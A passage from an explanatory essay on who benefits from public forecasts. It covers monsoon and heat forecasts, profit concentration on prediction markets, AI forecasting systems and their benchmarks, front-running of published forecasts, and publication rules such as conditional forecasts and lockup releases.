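In a longer 2002 article, the same researchers identified limited access to forecasts, poor understanding of them and unintended reactions as obstacles to their benefits. They also argued that anyone who claims a forecast benefits society should say whether that means workers, companies, consumers, particular regions or future generations. Future generations could lose out if crews who expect the fish to disappear catch as many as possible beforehand. The research covers one fishery during one El Niño, and it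 is better evidence of how a forecast can hurt people than of how much harm this one did.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Small farmers can benefit from a forecast if it arrives while they still have decisions to make. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers choose their crops and buy seed and fertiliser around the time the monsoon begins. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in 250 villages there. Farmers in some villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival more than a month ahead. Farmers in other villages were offered insurance that paid out if the monsoon came late, and the rest received neither.

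Farmers' responses to the forecast depended on when they had expected the monsoon. Those who learned that it would come later than they had thought cultivated about a fifth less land and spent less on some inputs, while those who learned that it would come earlier spent more on inputs. Insurance also encouraged farmers to invest, but it didn't lead them to change their crops, because it gave them no information about the coming season.

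This trial is much stronger evidence than the Peruvian case because the villages that received the forecast were chosen at random. It shows that poor farmers can understand and use a probabilistic forecast. But the trial reached only a small share of the region's farmers, so it can't show what would happen if all of them responded. If every farmer who expected a late monsoon planted a fifth less, food prices might rise. Higher prices would partly offset the farmers' smaller harvests, but people who buy food would pay more and labourers would have less planting work.

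### Weather forecasts and deaths

The best evidence that public forecasts benefit ordinary people comes from routine temperature forecasts. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared twelve years of American weather forecasts with records of deaths. More people died when a forecast was too mild, such as when a day forecast to be warm turned out dangerously hot, but deaths didn't fall when a forecast was too extreme. Because the two kinds of error don't cancel out, more accurate forecasts save lives even if the average forecast stays the same. Shrader and colleagues estimate that forecasts with half as much error would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States.

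Storm warnings seem to help too. *WSR-88D Radar, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2005) compared American tornadoes before and after the weather service installed better radar in each area, and estimated that deaths were about 45% lower afterwards and injuries about 40% lower. Better warnings are a likely reason, though other improvements over the same years may explain part of the fall.

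Heat forecasts avoid most of the problems in Peru. A person who stays indoors on a hot afternoon doesn't make the heat more dangerous for anyone else. The precautions are often easy, such as drinking more water or checking on an elderly relative. But a roofer who loses a day's pay if he stays home gives up more to protect himself than an office worker does, and national totals don't show whether he benefits as much from the forecasts.

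### Who makes money on prediction markets

Traders on Polymarket bet against one another, so before fees one trader's gain is another's loss. Researchers can use the exchange's public ledger to add up the gains and losses of each account, or wallet, but not of each person, because one person may own several wallets. Their results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things.

A working paper from London Business School and Yale covered 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram summarises the paper's argument that a small, well-informed minority makes prices accurate and the majority's losses pay for that accuracy. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues measured how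 concentrated the winnings were across 588 million trades. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) also describes a dataset of 588 million trades, from November 2022 to March 2026.

Bloomberg's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, compared heavy traders, most of which appear to be automated, with everyone else. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed a sample of 11,989 accounts.

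| Study | Period | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Business School and Yale | 2023–2025 | Market makers and traders whose gains luck is unlikely to explain (3.2% of accounts) | More than 30% of profits |
| Akey and colleagues | November 2022 to March 2026 | Top 1% of accounts that made money | 76.5% of profits |
| Silverman and colleagues | From early 2025 | Heavy traders, or "bots" | Combined profit of $131 million |
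| Pew Research Center | 7 May to 19 June 2026 | Median account | Loss of less than $2 |

The first two rows give different shares of profit because they group accounts differently. Akey and colleagues ranked accounts by how much they had won, so their top group, which made three-quarters of the profits, could include somebody who won one huge bet by luck. The London Business School and Yale team tried to leave such people out, and its group made only 30% of the profits despite being larger, at 3.2% of accounts. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, explains that the team considered only accounts with at least ten trades and compared each account's results with what random trades would have produced. Much of the profit outside the 3.2% went to winners whose results could have been luck.

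Akey's group is the top 1% of winning traders. About 69% of traders in the study lost money, so the group makes up roughly three in every thousand accounts. Edelstein (2026) reports in *Study* that an earlier version, covering trades up to October 2025, put the group's share of profits at 84.1%, which is why both this figure and the later one appear in the press.

Some of this concentration reflects how unevenly people bet. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts made up 79.2% of financial participation. If everyone flipped coins for stakes this unequal, a few accounts would still take most of the winnings, and a few others would take most of the losses. Repeated wins by the same traders are better evidence of skill. LeCompte reports that 44% of the traders the London Business School and Yale team classed as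 skilled were still skilled in later data. Only 3.1% of accounts were originally in that class, so luck is unlikely to explain all of their success.

Pew's finding that the typical user roughly broke even is consistent with the others, because large sums can move from losers to winners while the median account barely changes. About 58% of Pew's accounts gained or lost less than $100, but 7% made more than $1,000 and 9% lost more than $1,000. The typical user spent a little over $600 in six weeks and placed 46 trades averaging $6.50 each.

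Of the accounts Pew studied, 56% lost money, compared with 69% of Akey's. Pew's shorter period may explain some of this difference, because luck can more easily keep a losing trader ahead for six weeks than for three years. Pew also found its accounts through recent trades on ten popular events, so it probably missed many people who had tried the site once and left. Almost half of the two million accounts in Bloomberg's analysis had made or lost less than $10.

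Winnings from bets on a single subject can be even more concentrated. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites Anti-Corruption Data Collective figures for the November 2026 elections. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, about $23 million, and more than half of all accounts lost money.

Kalshi doesn't publish results for individual users. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that people who accepted other traders' offers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, or less than two cents per dollar on more than $32 billion of trading. The institute, which wants stricter regulation, counts everyone who accepted an offer as a retail trader. Professionals accept offers too, so the true loss to ordinary users could be higher or lower. An overall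 loss is more credible than the exact amount, because Kalshi itself says that nearly three times as many of its users lose money as make it.

### Why picking winners did not pay

Joshua Della Vedova, a business professor at the University of San Diego, found that retail traders on Polymarket backed the winning side 51.3% of the time but still lost money, while bots did so 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises his study, which covered 222 million trades. He defined a bot as an account that made at least 1,000 trades in total or averaged at least 50 on the days it traded, and Bloomberg used the same definition.

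A trader can be right more often than another and still lose money, because a contract's price determines how much a correct bet earns. Suppose Ann buys 100 contracts on different events at 50 cents each, and 55 of them pay $1. She spends $50 and receives $55. Ben waits until events look more certain and buys 100 contracts at 85 cents each, of which 80 pay $1. He spends $85 and receives $80.

Retail traders tended to behave like Ben. They bought about three days before a market was settled, when the price already reflected much of what they knew. Bots bought more than eight days before settlement, and Quantpedia attributes about 70% of their advantage to timing. Most of the rest came from trading at better prices. If a contract is worth 60 cents, a market maker may offer to buy it at 59 and sell it at 61. Someone who buys immediately pays 61 and loses a cent on average, while a patient trader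 can offer 59 and wait for a seller.

Akey and colleagues also found that successful traders mostly made offers, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them. Edelstein reports that in the earlier version of their study, only making offers, rather than only accepting them, was associated with a 36-percentage-point lower chance of losing money. But a novice wouldn't necessarily profit just by making offers, because when news breaks, faster traders can accept them before she can withdraw them.

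Della Vedova's results do not fully support his conclusion that execution, not information, determines who profits. If a trader buys at 50 cents before the price rises to 85, his method counts her good price as execution, whether she placed a patient order or had better information. The London Business School and Yale team found that its skilled minority's trades predicted later prices and final outcomes, which suggests that some of them did have better information. The 51.3% figure is a poor measure of how well retail traders forecast, because anyone can be right more often by buying favourites. Quantpedia notes that no group was right more often than the prices it paid implied.

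The bots' success is also uneven. Silverman and colleagues report that most bots lost money and that 823 accounts with profits above $100,000 made most of the group's gains. The definition of a bot may also overstate their success, because an account that loses all its money early may never make enough trades to count as a bot.

Many retail traders also seem to prefer betting on "Yes". *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bought too much "Yes" in markets that mostly settled as "No". Market makers could sell it to them at a profit that more than covered their losses to better-informed traders. Polymarket's public ledger lets traders copy accounts that have made money, but *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested this and found that it wasn't reliably profitable. Like the famous investor's followers, copiers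 often buy after the price has risen.

### Reading the price without betting

People who never bet can still use a prediction market's price, just as the miller ordered grain from abroad when wheat became more expensive. If the price is accurate, an importer who reads that a new tariff has a 50% chance of starting next month may save thousands of dollars by ordering stock early. Losing bettors paid for the forecast she used. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"* (2024) argues that such bettors are necessary because informed traders need someone to win money from.

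How much readers gain from a forecast depends on whether they already had a better free one. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* gives the main poll-based models average Brier scores of 0.241 to 0.252 (lower is better) for the last month of the 2024 presidential race, worse than the prices on any exchange in the study. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so these were not independent tests. In 24 House races, where people had traded less than $250,000 in total, readers would have done better with FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model, which scored 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

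Gomez-Cram reports that Polymarket correctly predicted whether companies would beat analysts' earnings forecasts 78% of the time on the day before the announcement, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. But roughly three-quarters of large American companies beat the consensus in a typical quarter, according to the data company FactSet, so always guessing "yes" might do nearly as well as the market. Gomez-Cram, Guo and colleagues provide better evidence by converting the market's probabilities into forecasts of the earnings themselves. These forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the analysts' and helped predict how share prices would react.

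The importer's benefit grows with the size of her business, so a large retailer may gain far more from the same price. A voter who reads election odds may learn something but have no decision that depends on it. Since public prices are free, even small benefits to millions of readers could add up to more than the bettors' losses, but nobody seems to have measured those benefits.

### When people rely too much on a public number

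A public forecast can also make people's decisions worse if they follow it too closely. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to be right but also want to match everyone else. A trader valuing a share, for example, profits partly from knowing what the company is worth and partly from knowing what other traders will pay. Everyone sees the same public estimate, and each person also has a private one. The public estimate is a better guide to what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

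Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β the precision of each private one, where precision is one divided by the average squared error. If *r* is how much people care about matching others, from 0 to 1, they give the public estimate a weight of

α / [α + (1 − *r*)β]

and their average squared error is

[α + (1 − *r*)²β] / [α + (1 − *r*)β]²

With *r* = 0.75 and β = 1, a poor public estimate is worse than none:

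| Precision of the public estimate | Weight people give it | Weight that would be most accurate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| One-eighth of the private one | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| Half | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Double | 89% | 67% | 0.41 |

Morris and Shin assume that society as a whole gains nothing when people match one another, since one trader's gain from guessing what others will pay is another's loss. In their model, welfare depends only on how close people get to the truth. Some readers took their paper as an argument for central banks to say less.

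In a 2006 comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con*, Svensson replied that the harmful cases are unusual. In the model, making a public estimate more precise can do harm only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information. Publishing an estimate at least as precise as that private information is always better than publishing none, however much people want to match one another. A central bank's inflation forecast is probably that precise, because the bank has a large staff and most people know little about inflation beyond the prices they pay.

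Svensson's reply is convincing for national economic statistics but less convincing for forecasts about small places. People buying houses in a village may know which lane floods every winter, while a published price forecast for the village uses only regional averages. If each buyer pays the forecast price because she expects to resell to someone who will rely on the forecast, houses on that lane will cost too much. The last buyer loses money when the lane floods and nobody will pay the forecast price.

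## Whether openly published AI forecasts serve citizens or better-resourced actors

Few people would pay a professional forecaster to predict which lane in a village will flood, but an AI forecaster can research a question that small for a few dollars. In the summer of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried one made by the start-up FutureSearch and wrote about it in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040.

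The system started three subagents, separate runs of a language model that each research part of a question. Within two minutes they had read 16 websites, and the system was checking whether air-cleaning equipment could work in ordinary homes. After five minutes it gave a forecast of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's timetable left little room for delay, that few people would use nasal sprays regularly to avoid a mild illness, and that the United States doesn't count colds well enough to prove they had halved. The forecast cited 212 sources and cost $8.

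A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments, gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who read the same articles can make the same mistake, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

### From question to probability

Other leading systems follow similar steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one built by Cassi AI. The system first writes smaller questions and search queries, then collects recent articles and discards old or irrelevant ones. Several language models make forecasts from the remaining articles, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

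Language models have consistent biases, so some developers add a statistical correction as a final step. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one such system. For example, if events that a system rates at 80% have happened 90% of the time, the correction would change an answer of 80% to 90%.

The main advantage of these systems is how much they can read. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The newsletter also says the agents can't open some web pages that a person can, and that they are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability.

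### How accurate they are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests forecasters on questions that have no answer yet. In July 2026 it reported that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi's system came top. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time (*p* = 0.41). The test therefore found no clear difference, but it doesn't rule one out.

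The human forecasts were also two years old. Superforecasters had answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered later questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair.

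A less obvious problem is that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, works out how well a forecaster would do by copying that price:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions (100 is perfect) |
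|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| Typical basic language model, without the price | 51.5 |
| Typical basic language model, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The basic models had no search tools, so the second row probably understates what a full research system could do without seeing a price.

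An AI forecast may therefore add little for a citizen who can already look up a busy market's price. It should be most useful on questions without a market, such as the one about the flooded lane, but there is much less evidence of its accuracy there. The AIA system was also less accurate than the price on heavily traded questions. However, combining its forecast with the price gave better results than the price alone, so its research had found something traders missed.

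AI systems have since done well against people in open competition. According to the Hindustan Times, they took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. The cup had hundreds of entrants, though they didn't necessarily include the world's best human forecasters. Luck also matters in a contest with only about fifty questions. Preseen came third in the spring but missed the top five in the next round.

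The cup covers four months, so it can't show how well AI systems forecast years ahead. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods that long, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a proper test. Evidence is also weak for conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. A later Astral Codex Ten post reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Anyone choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, and the start-ups already sell them.

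### Whether human forecasters are near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict such events, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit. If they are right, a fund that spends millions on a private AI forecaster can't predict these events much better than a citizen with a good public one, though it can still act faster and on more questions. Otherwise, the most expensive systems could become far more accurate than public ones.

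Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that supports the first view, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies that leagues keep sport unpredictable by making teams as equal as they can. He adds that using a market improved predictions half as much as knowing the two teams' past results did, which makes 3% look less trivial. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. The results from 2026 fit either view, because a system about to stop improving and one about to overtake everyone would both look roughly equal to the best people now.

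### What citizens can do with a cheap forecast

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so usually only institutions with important questions buy one. With an $8 AI forecast, a reader can check a charity's claims before donating, or a parent can estimate how likely a new school is to open on time.

The reasons for a forecast may be more useful than the number. A reader who doubts the 7% forecast can look up whether the United States lacks good data on colds. But 212 sources are too many to check, and they don't explain why the answer was 7% and not 12%. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) proposes a method that shows readers how much each consideration counted toward the probability.

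Published forecasts also give journalists something to compare with official claims. Suppose a minister says in January that a hospital will open by June, and a public AI forecast gives this a 15% chance because the builders haven't connected the electricity. A reporter can ask the minister about the electricity even if the 15% is badly wrong. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has already published forecasts and reasons from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts.

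People can still reject forecasts they dislike. Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with monitoring of data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Many people in his movement were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he remained hopeful because he thought the question was too unusual for the systems to judge. He may be right, but the minister could make the same argument about the hospital. The forecast could also be self-defeating if donors who saw "1%" worked harder, or self-fulfilling if they gave up.

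A proposal from within FutureSearch would treat AI forecasting as a public good, with grant funding and open code. AI agents would divide up the research, check one another's findings and store them for reuse, instead of hundreds of systems competing on the same question. Anyone could trace a conclusion back to its sources. The argument for publishing the results, and not just giving decision-makers better private tools, is that people rarely look for evidence against plans they have committed to, but public forecasts could reach them through news reports, colleagues and chatbots.

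The proposal's most persuasive argument is that research can be reused, because a finding costs no more to produce when a thousand people use it. Grants would remove the need to please paying customers, but whoever chose the questions would still decide what the public heard about. The proposal is mainly about the future of AI, and top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. FutureSearch also sells forecasts, so it would benefit if the public came to rely on them.

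### Monsoon forecasts by text message

The largest free AI forecast for ordinary people so far is a weather forecast, produced by models trained on weather records rather than by language models. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages with the probability that the monsoon would reach their area in the coming weeks. A scientist at the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a University of Chicago group that worked on the programme, said that such models can run on a laptop once trained.

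Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that a forecast has to improve on what farmers already know. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will arrive in the week after 26 June. But if the rains haven't arrived by then, which a farmer can see, the chance is 42%. A system that then predicted 25% would look like an improvement on the 9% figure but would mislead a farmer who had already worked out the 42%.

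At longer ranges the AI models alone failed this test, so the team combined two of them with the updated historical estimate. For the years 2000 to 2024, the combination's one-week-ahead forecasts had a Brier score about 15% better than the updated estimate's. In 2025, when the monsoon stalled unusually on its way north, the messages scored about 20% better than the fixed historical dates, which did badly that year. The messages gave probabilities rather than instructions, because a farmer with irrigation can risk planting early when a neighbour without it can't.

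The effect of the messages is less clear. India's Press Information Bureau says that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* adds that government call centres surveyed the farmers by telephone in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Neither account mentions a comparison group, and many farmers change their plans every year anyway. Some may also have told a government caller what they thought the caller wanted to hear.

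Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test of a forecast's value than one season's harvest, because a cautious farmer may sensibly accept a smaller crop to reduce risk. But this test requires comparing farmers who received the forecast with similar farmers who didn't, as the Telangana trial did. The messages may still have had a large effect, since even a small benefit for each of 38 million farmers would be large in total. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that India's weather office launched its own AI monsoon model the following May.

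### What richer actors can do with the same tools

Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can act fast when they see a chance of profit. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, he also predicts that AI systems will soon dominate consumer prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, leaving little for people who can't afford such systems. Toby Shevlane of Mantic says some of its customers already use its forecasts for trading.

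These founders sell forecasts, and a founder who says hedge funds are buying them also warns other funds that they may fall behind. But the claims are plausible, since a small minority of accounts already takes most of the profits on Polymarket.

The trading results should be read with more caution. Theo Summer, Preseen's other co-founder, used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, which the Hindustan Times calls the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. He multiplied his money by about 55,000. A gambler who keeps staking everything on fair bets has about one chance in 55,000 of doing that, so about 18 of every million who tried would succeed by luck. A long run of small, separate bets would be much stronger evidence of skill, and Alexander says AI traders can bet on hundreds of markets a week. But nobody seems to have published an independent audit of Summer's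 trades.

FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained a more ordinary 6% between June and September, too short a period to separate skill from luck. FutureSearch also claims to be beating the stock market by a wide margin. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a research review, calls the evidence for AI forecasting systems mixed and mentions PolyBench, a test in which they lost money in simulated trading.

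Even real profits may not last. A founder with the same Kalshi record told Alexander he couldn't repeat it, because his AI had already taken the easy money and others with similar systems were competing for the rest.

Richer actors can also buy better information. Mantic gives its AI specialised, paywalled datasets that a public system reading only the open web would miss. But a good forecaster needn't be expensive to build. Jeffrey Liang, who won the September cup, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Rich actors' larger advantage is probably that they can do more with a forecast.

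Better-resourced actors can ask many more questions. Suppose a campaign has ten yes-or-no choices to make, such as whether to run a certain advertisement or hold a rally in a certain town. These make 1,024 possible plans, and forecasting all of them would cost about $8,200 at the price Alexander paid. The campaign would see how the forecast changed with each plan, while voters would see one public forecast of the election. The campaign could also test privately how an announcement or a planted article would change the public forecast.

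But errors in the forecasts can mislead a campaign that compares many plans. If none of the 1,024 plans made any difference and each forecast had an independent random error of about two percentage points, the best-looking plan would still appear to add about 6.5 points to the candidate's chances. The campaign would simply have picked the plan whose forecast had the largest error in its favor. Such private searches will become much more valuable if conditional forecasts improve.

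### Whether publication gives powerful actors a free signal

One objection to publishing good forecasts is that powerful actors will make better use of them than citizens will. The strength of this objection depends first on what those actors would have known anyway.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to extend a tram line. A house near the route is worth $300,000 without the tram and $400,000 with it. A property developer has his own AI forecaster, which correctly gives the tram an 80% chance, so to him the house is worth $380,000 on average. The owner has no forecast and guesses 20%, so she will sell for $320,000. If a public forecast appears and she believes it, the price changes:

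| Public forecast | Price the owner will accept | Developer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $320,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $310,000 | $70,000 |
| 70% | $370,000 | $10,000 |
| 80% | $380,000 | $0 |

If a public forecast matches the developer's own, he learns nothing new about the tram and loses his whole advantage. Even a slightly worse public forecast of 70% moves $50,000 from him to the owner. So if stronger actors already have private forecasts, publication mainly helps the people they trade with.

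However, the public forecast also shows him what other people will believe. Without it, he has to guess what each owner will accept, and might offer $340,000 to somebody who would have taken $320,000. If the public forecast is 10%, he knows he can offer $310,000 to every owner who trusts it. The further the public forecast is from his own, the more this knowledge is worth. A poor forecast can also hurt an owner who knew better. If she had gone to council meetings and thought the tram had a 60% chance, believing a public forecast of 40% would cost her $20,000. Aitken and colleagues describe the same danger for farmers who take a forecast at face value.

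The free-signal objection is much stronger if the developer has no forecaster of his own. Suppose he also thinks the chance is 20% until a public forecast of 80% appears at nine in the morning. By lunchtime he has phoned fifty owners and offered each $325,000. If ten who haven't seen the forecast agree to sell, he gains $550,000 on average, all because of the publication. This is front-running, and it would be harder if the owners received the forecast by text message at the same time he did.

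Cheap AI forecasting makes this second case less common, because few developers will lack a forecast that costs $8. The owner could buy one too, but only if she thought to ask about the tram. A published forecast can reach people who would never have asked, as the monsoon messages did.

The homeowner also has to be able to act on the forecast. If she must sell by the end of the month and the developer is the only buyer, she may have to accept $320,000 even if she knows the house is worth more. The developer can wait, borrow money or buy a house on another street. The forecast doesn't give her any of those options, although it may give her a reason to delay the sale if she can.

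The developer and the owner have opposite interests because he pays the price she receives. Many forecasts involve less conflict. A seed dealer who reads the monsoon forecast can order the right varieties in time, which helps the farmers who buy from him, unless he is the only dealer in the district and uses the forecast to raise his prices.

Conflict between citizens and better-resourced actors matters most when the stronger side can change the event as well as bet or trade on it. Suppose a public AI forecast predicts that 50,000 people will march against a government. If the police already have informers and mobile phone data, they will learn little from the forecast. It may be much more useful to potential marchers, some of whom will go only if they expect a large crowd. But the police can also see that the forecast is encouraging people, and they can close the railway station that morning.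 Police without good sources would gain more from the forecast, because it could give them time to ban the march before anyone sets out.

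## Rules of publication that limit gaming, and what they cost

A publisher can choose what to publish, when, and in how much detail, but it can't stop the police or a property developer from acting on a forecast. Exchanges and governments can restrict which events people bet on and who may bet on each. Most of these rules deal with only one or two kinds of abuse, and they usually disadvantage honest readers too.

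### A separate forecast for each action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simplified Covid example to show how conditional forecasts can avoid defeating themselves. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one is certain. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it, so no single number is right. If the forecaster instead publishes two numbers, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, the officials order distancing and there is no large outbreak. Both numbers would be correct whatever the officials decided.

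This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that without this condition, forecasters who know only what influences what cannot be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

Conditional forecasts also let scientists warn the public without exaggerating. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists worry about publishing forecasts that account for future climate policies, because a milder forecast might weaken the concern that leads to those policies. They can avoid this problem by publishing one forecast that assumes no action and another that assumes emissions cuts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes temperature projections for several levels of emissions.

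In an epidemic, a forecast can affect infections without any official decision. Residents who read that hospitals will fill up without a stay-at-home order may stay home anyway, which would make the "no order" forecast wrong. The forecaster could also make the forecast conditional on how much people reduce their contacts. But three levels of contact and five yes-or-no policies make 96 combinations, only one of which will happen.

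Nobody can score the forecasts for the other 95, and a forecaster can exploit this. Boeken and colleagues adapt an earlier example, which we can apply to a city choosing between two bus routes. Route A has a 50% chance of attracting enough passengers and Route B has a 25% chance. The city picks whichever has the higher forecast, then scores the forecaster on that route alone:

| Forecasts for A and B | Route chosen | True chance of success | Expected squared error |
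|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% and 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |

The forecaster gets a better score by making the city choose B, the worse route, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's result. The city can check only one forecast, and that forecast is accurate. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this manipulation in general.

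The city could pay mainly for success instead. If the forecaster gets $100 when the chosen route succeeds and up to $20 for accuracy, they earn $65 on average by forecasting honestly and about $41 by steering the city to Route B. But the forecaster then has a stake in the outcome, and residents who don't want the bus may trust the forecasts less.

Alternatively, the city could choose at random, with a 10% chance of picking Route B, and give more weight to the score for whichever route it was less likely to choose. This restores the incentive to be honest, but it lowers the average chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. A lender making thousands of loans might also be able to estimate how predictable each option is and adjust the scores, but a city can't do this for a particular tram line because it builds the line only once.

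Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead people about what their actions will cause. Suppose a mayor closes schools in every severe outbreak and in no mild ones. Hospitals fill up in 40% of outbreaks with closures and 5% of those without. Closures halve the risk in severe outbreaks, where hospitals would have filled up 80% of the time if schools had stayed open, but a reader who sees only the 40% and 5% figures might conclude that closing schools fills hospitals. The 40% forecast covers only severe outbreaks, so it doesn't tell a mayor how closing schools would change the outcome. An experiment could measure that effect, or forecasters could compare outbreaks of similar severity.

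Conditional forecasts don't prevent front-running either. An optimiser can use them to see which decision to lobby for. AI forecasters also seem to do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Releasing a forecast to everyone at once

Releasing a forecast to everyone at once stops people from trading on early access to it. In 1905, Edwin Holmes, a statistician at the US Department of Agriculture, leaked cotton estimates to speculators, reportedly by raising or lowering a window blind.

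Staff now finish the main crop reports in a locked part of the department's headquarters. They hand in their phones and close the blinds, guards watch the doors, and technicians cut the outside telephone and internet connections. Nobody can leave until the report comes out at noon. State offices encrypt the most sensitive figures before sending them. These precautions appear to work, although a successful leak might never be discovered.

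The department used to let journalists into the locked area to prepare their stories. At noon, their news agencies could send the figures to trading clients about two seconds before the public could download them. The department ended this access in August 2018. The release is now fairer, but reporters have less time to understand a report before they explain it.

A farmer who opens the report at noon is still far behind a computer that can extract the corn figures in milliseconds. A pause in trading would help more. Until 2012, the department published at 8:30 a.m., when the Chicago grain market was closed, and traders had about two hours to read the report before trading resumed. Then a rival exchange launched grain contracts that traded for most of the day and night, and Chicago extended its hours. A pause also stops farmers and millers from protecting themselves against price changes,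 so they may prefer an exchange that stays open.

Publishers of AI forecasts could copy the fixed release time and give paying clients no early access to the numbers. This would be harder for a service that answers questions on request, because the first person to ask a question gets the answer before anyone else.

### Secret formulas, and formulas that expect gaming

A mayor who expects the fire chief to game a published formula could keep part of it secret. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employee who has two tasks and knows better than his employer which is easier for him. If he knows how he will be paid, he may do too much of the easier task.

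Suppose the chief has 100 hours for fitting alarms and inspecting flats. At the end of the year, the mayor will toss a coin to choose one task and pay him $100 for each hour he spent on it. He will get either $10,000 or nothing if he spends all his time on alarms, and a certain $5,000 if he divides it equally. Both choices pay the same on average, so a chief who dislikes risk will do some of both tasks unless he much prefers one.

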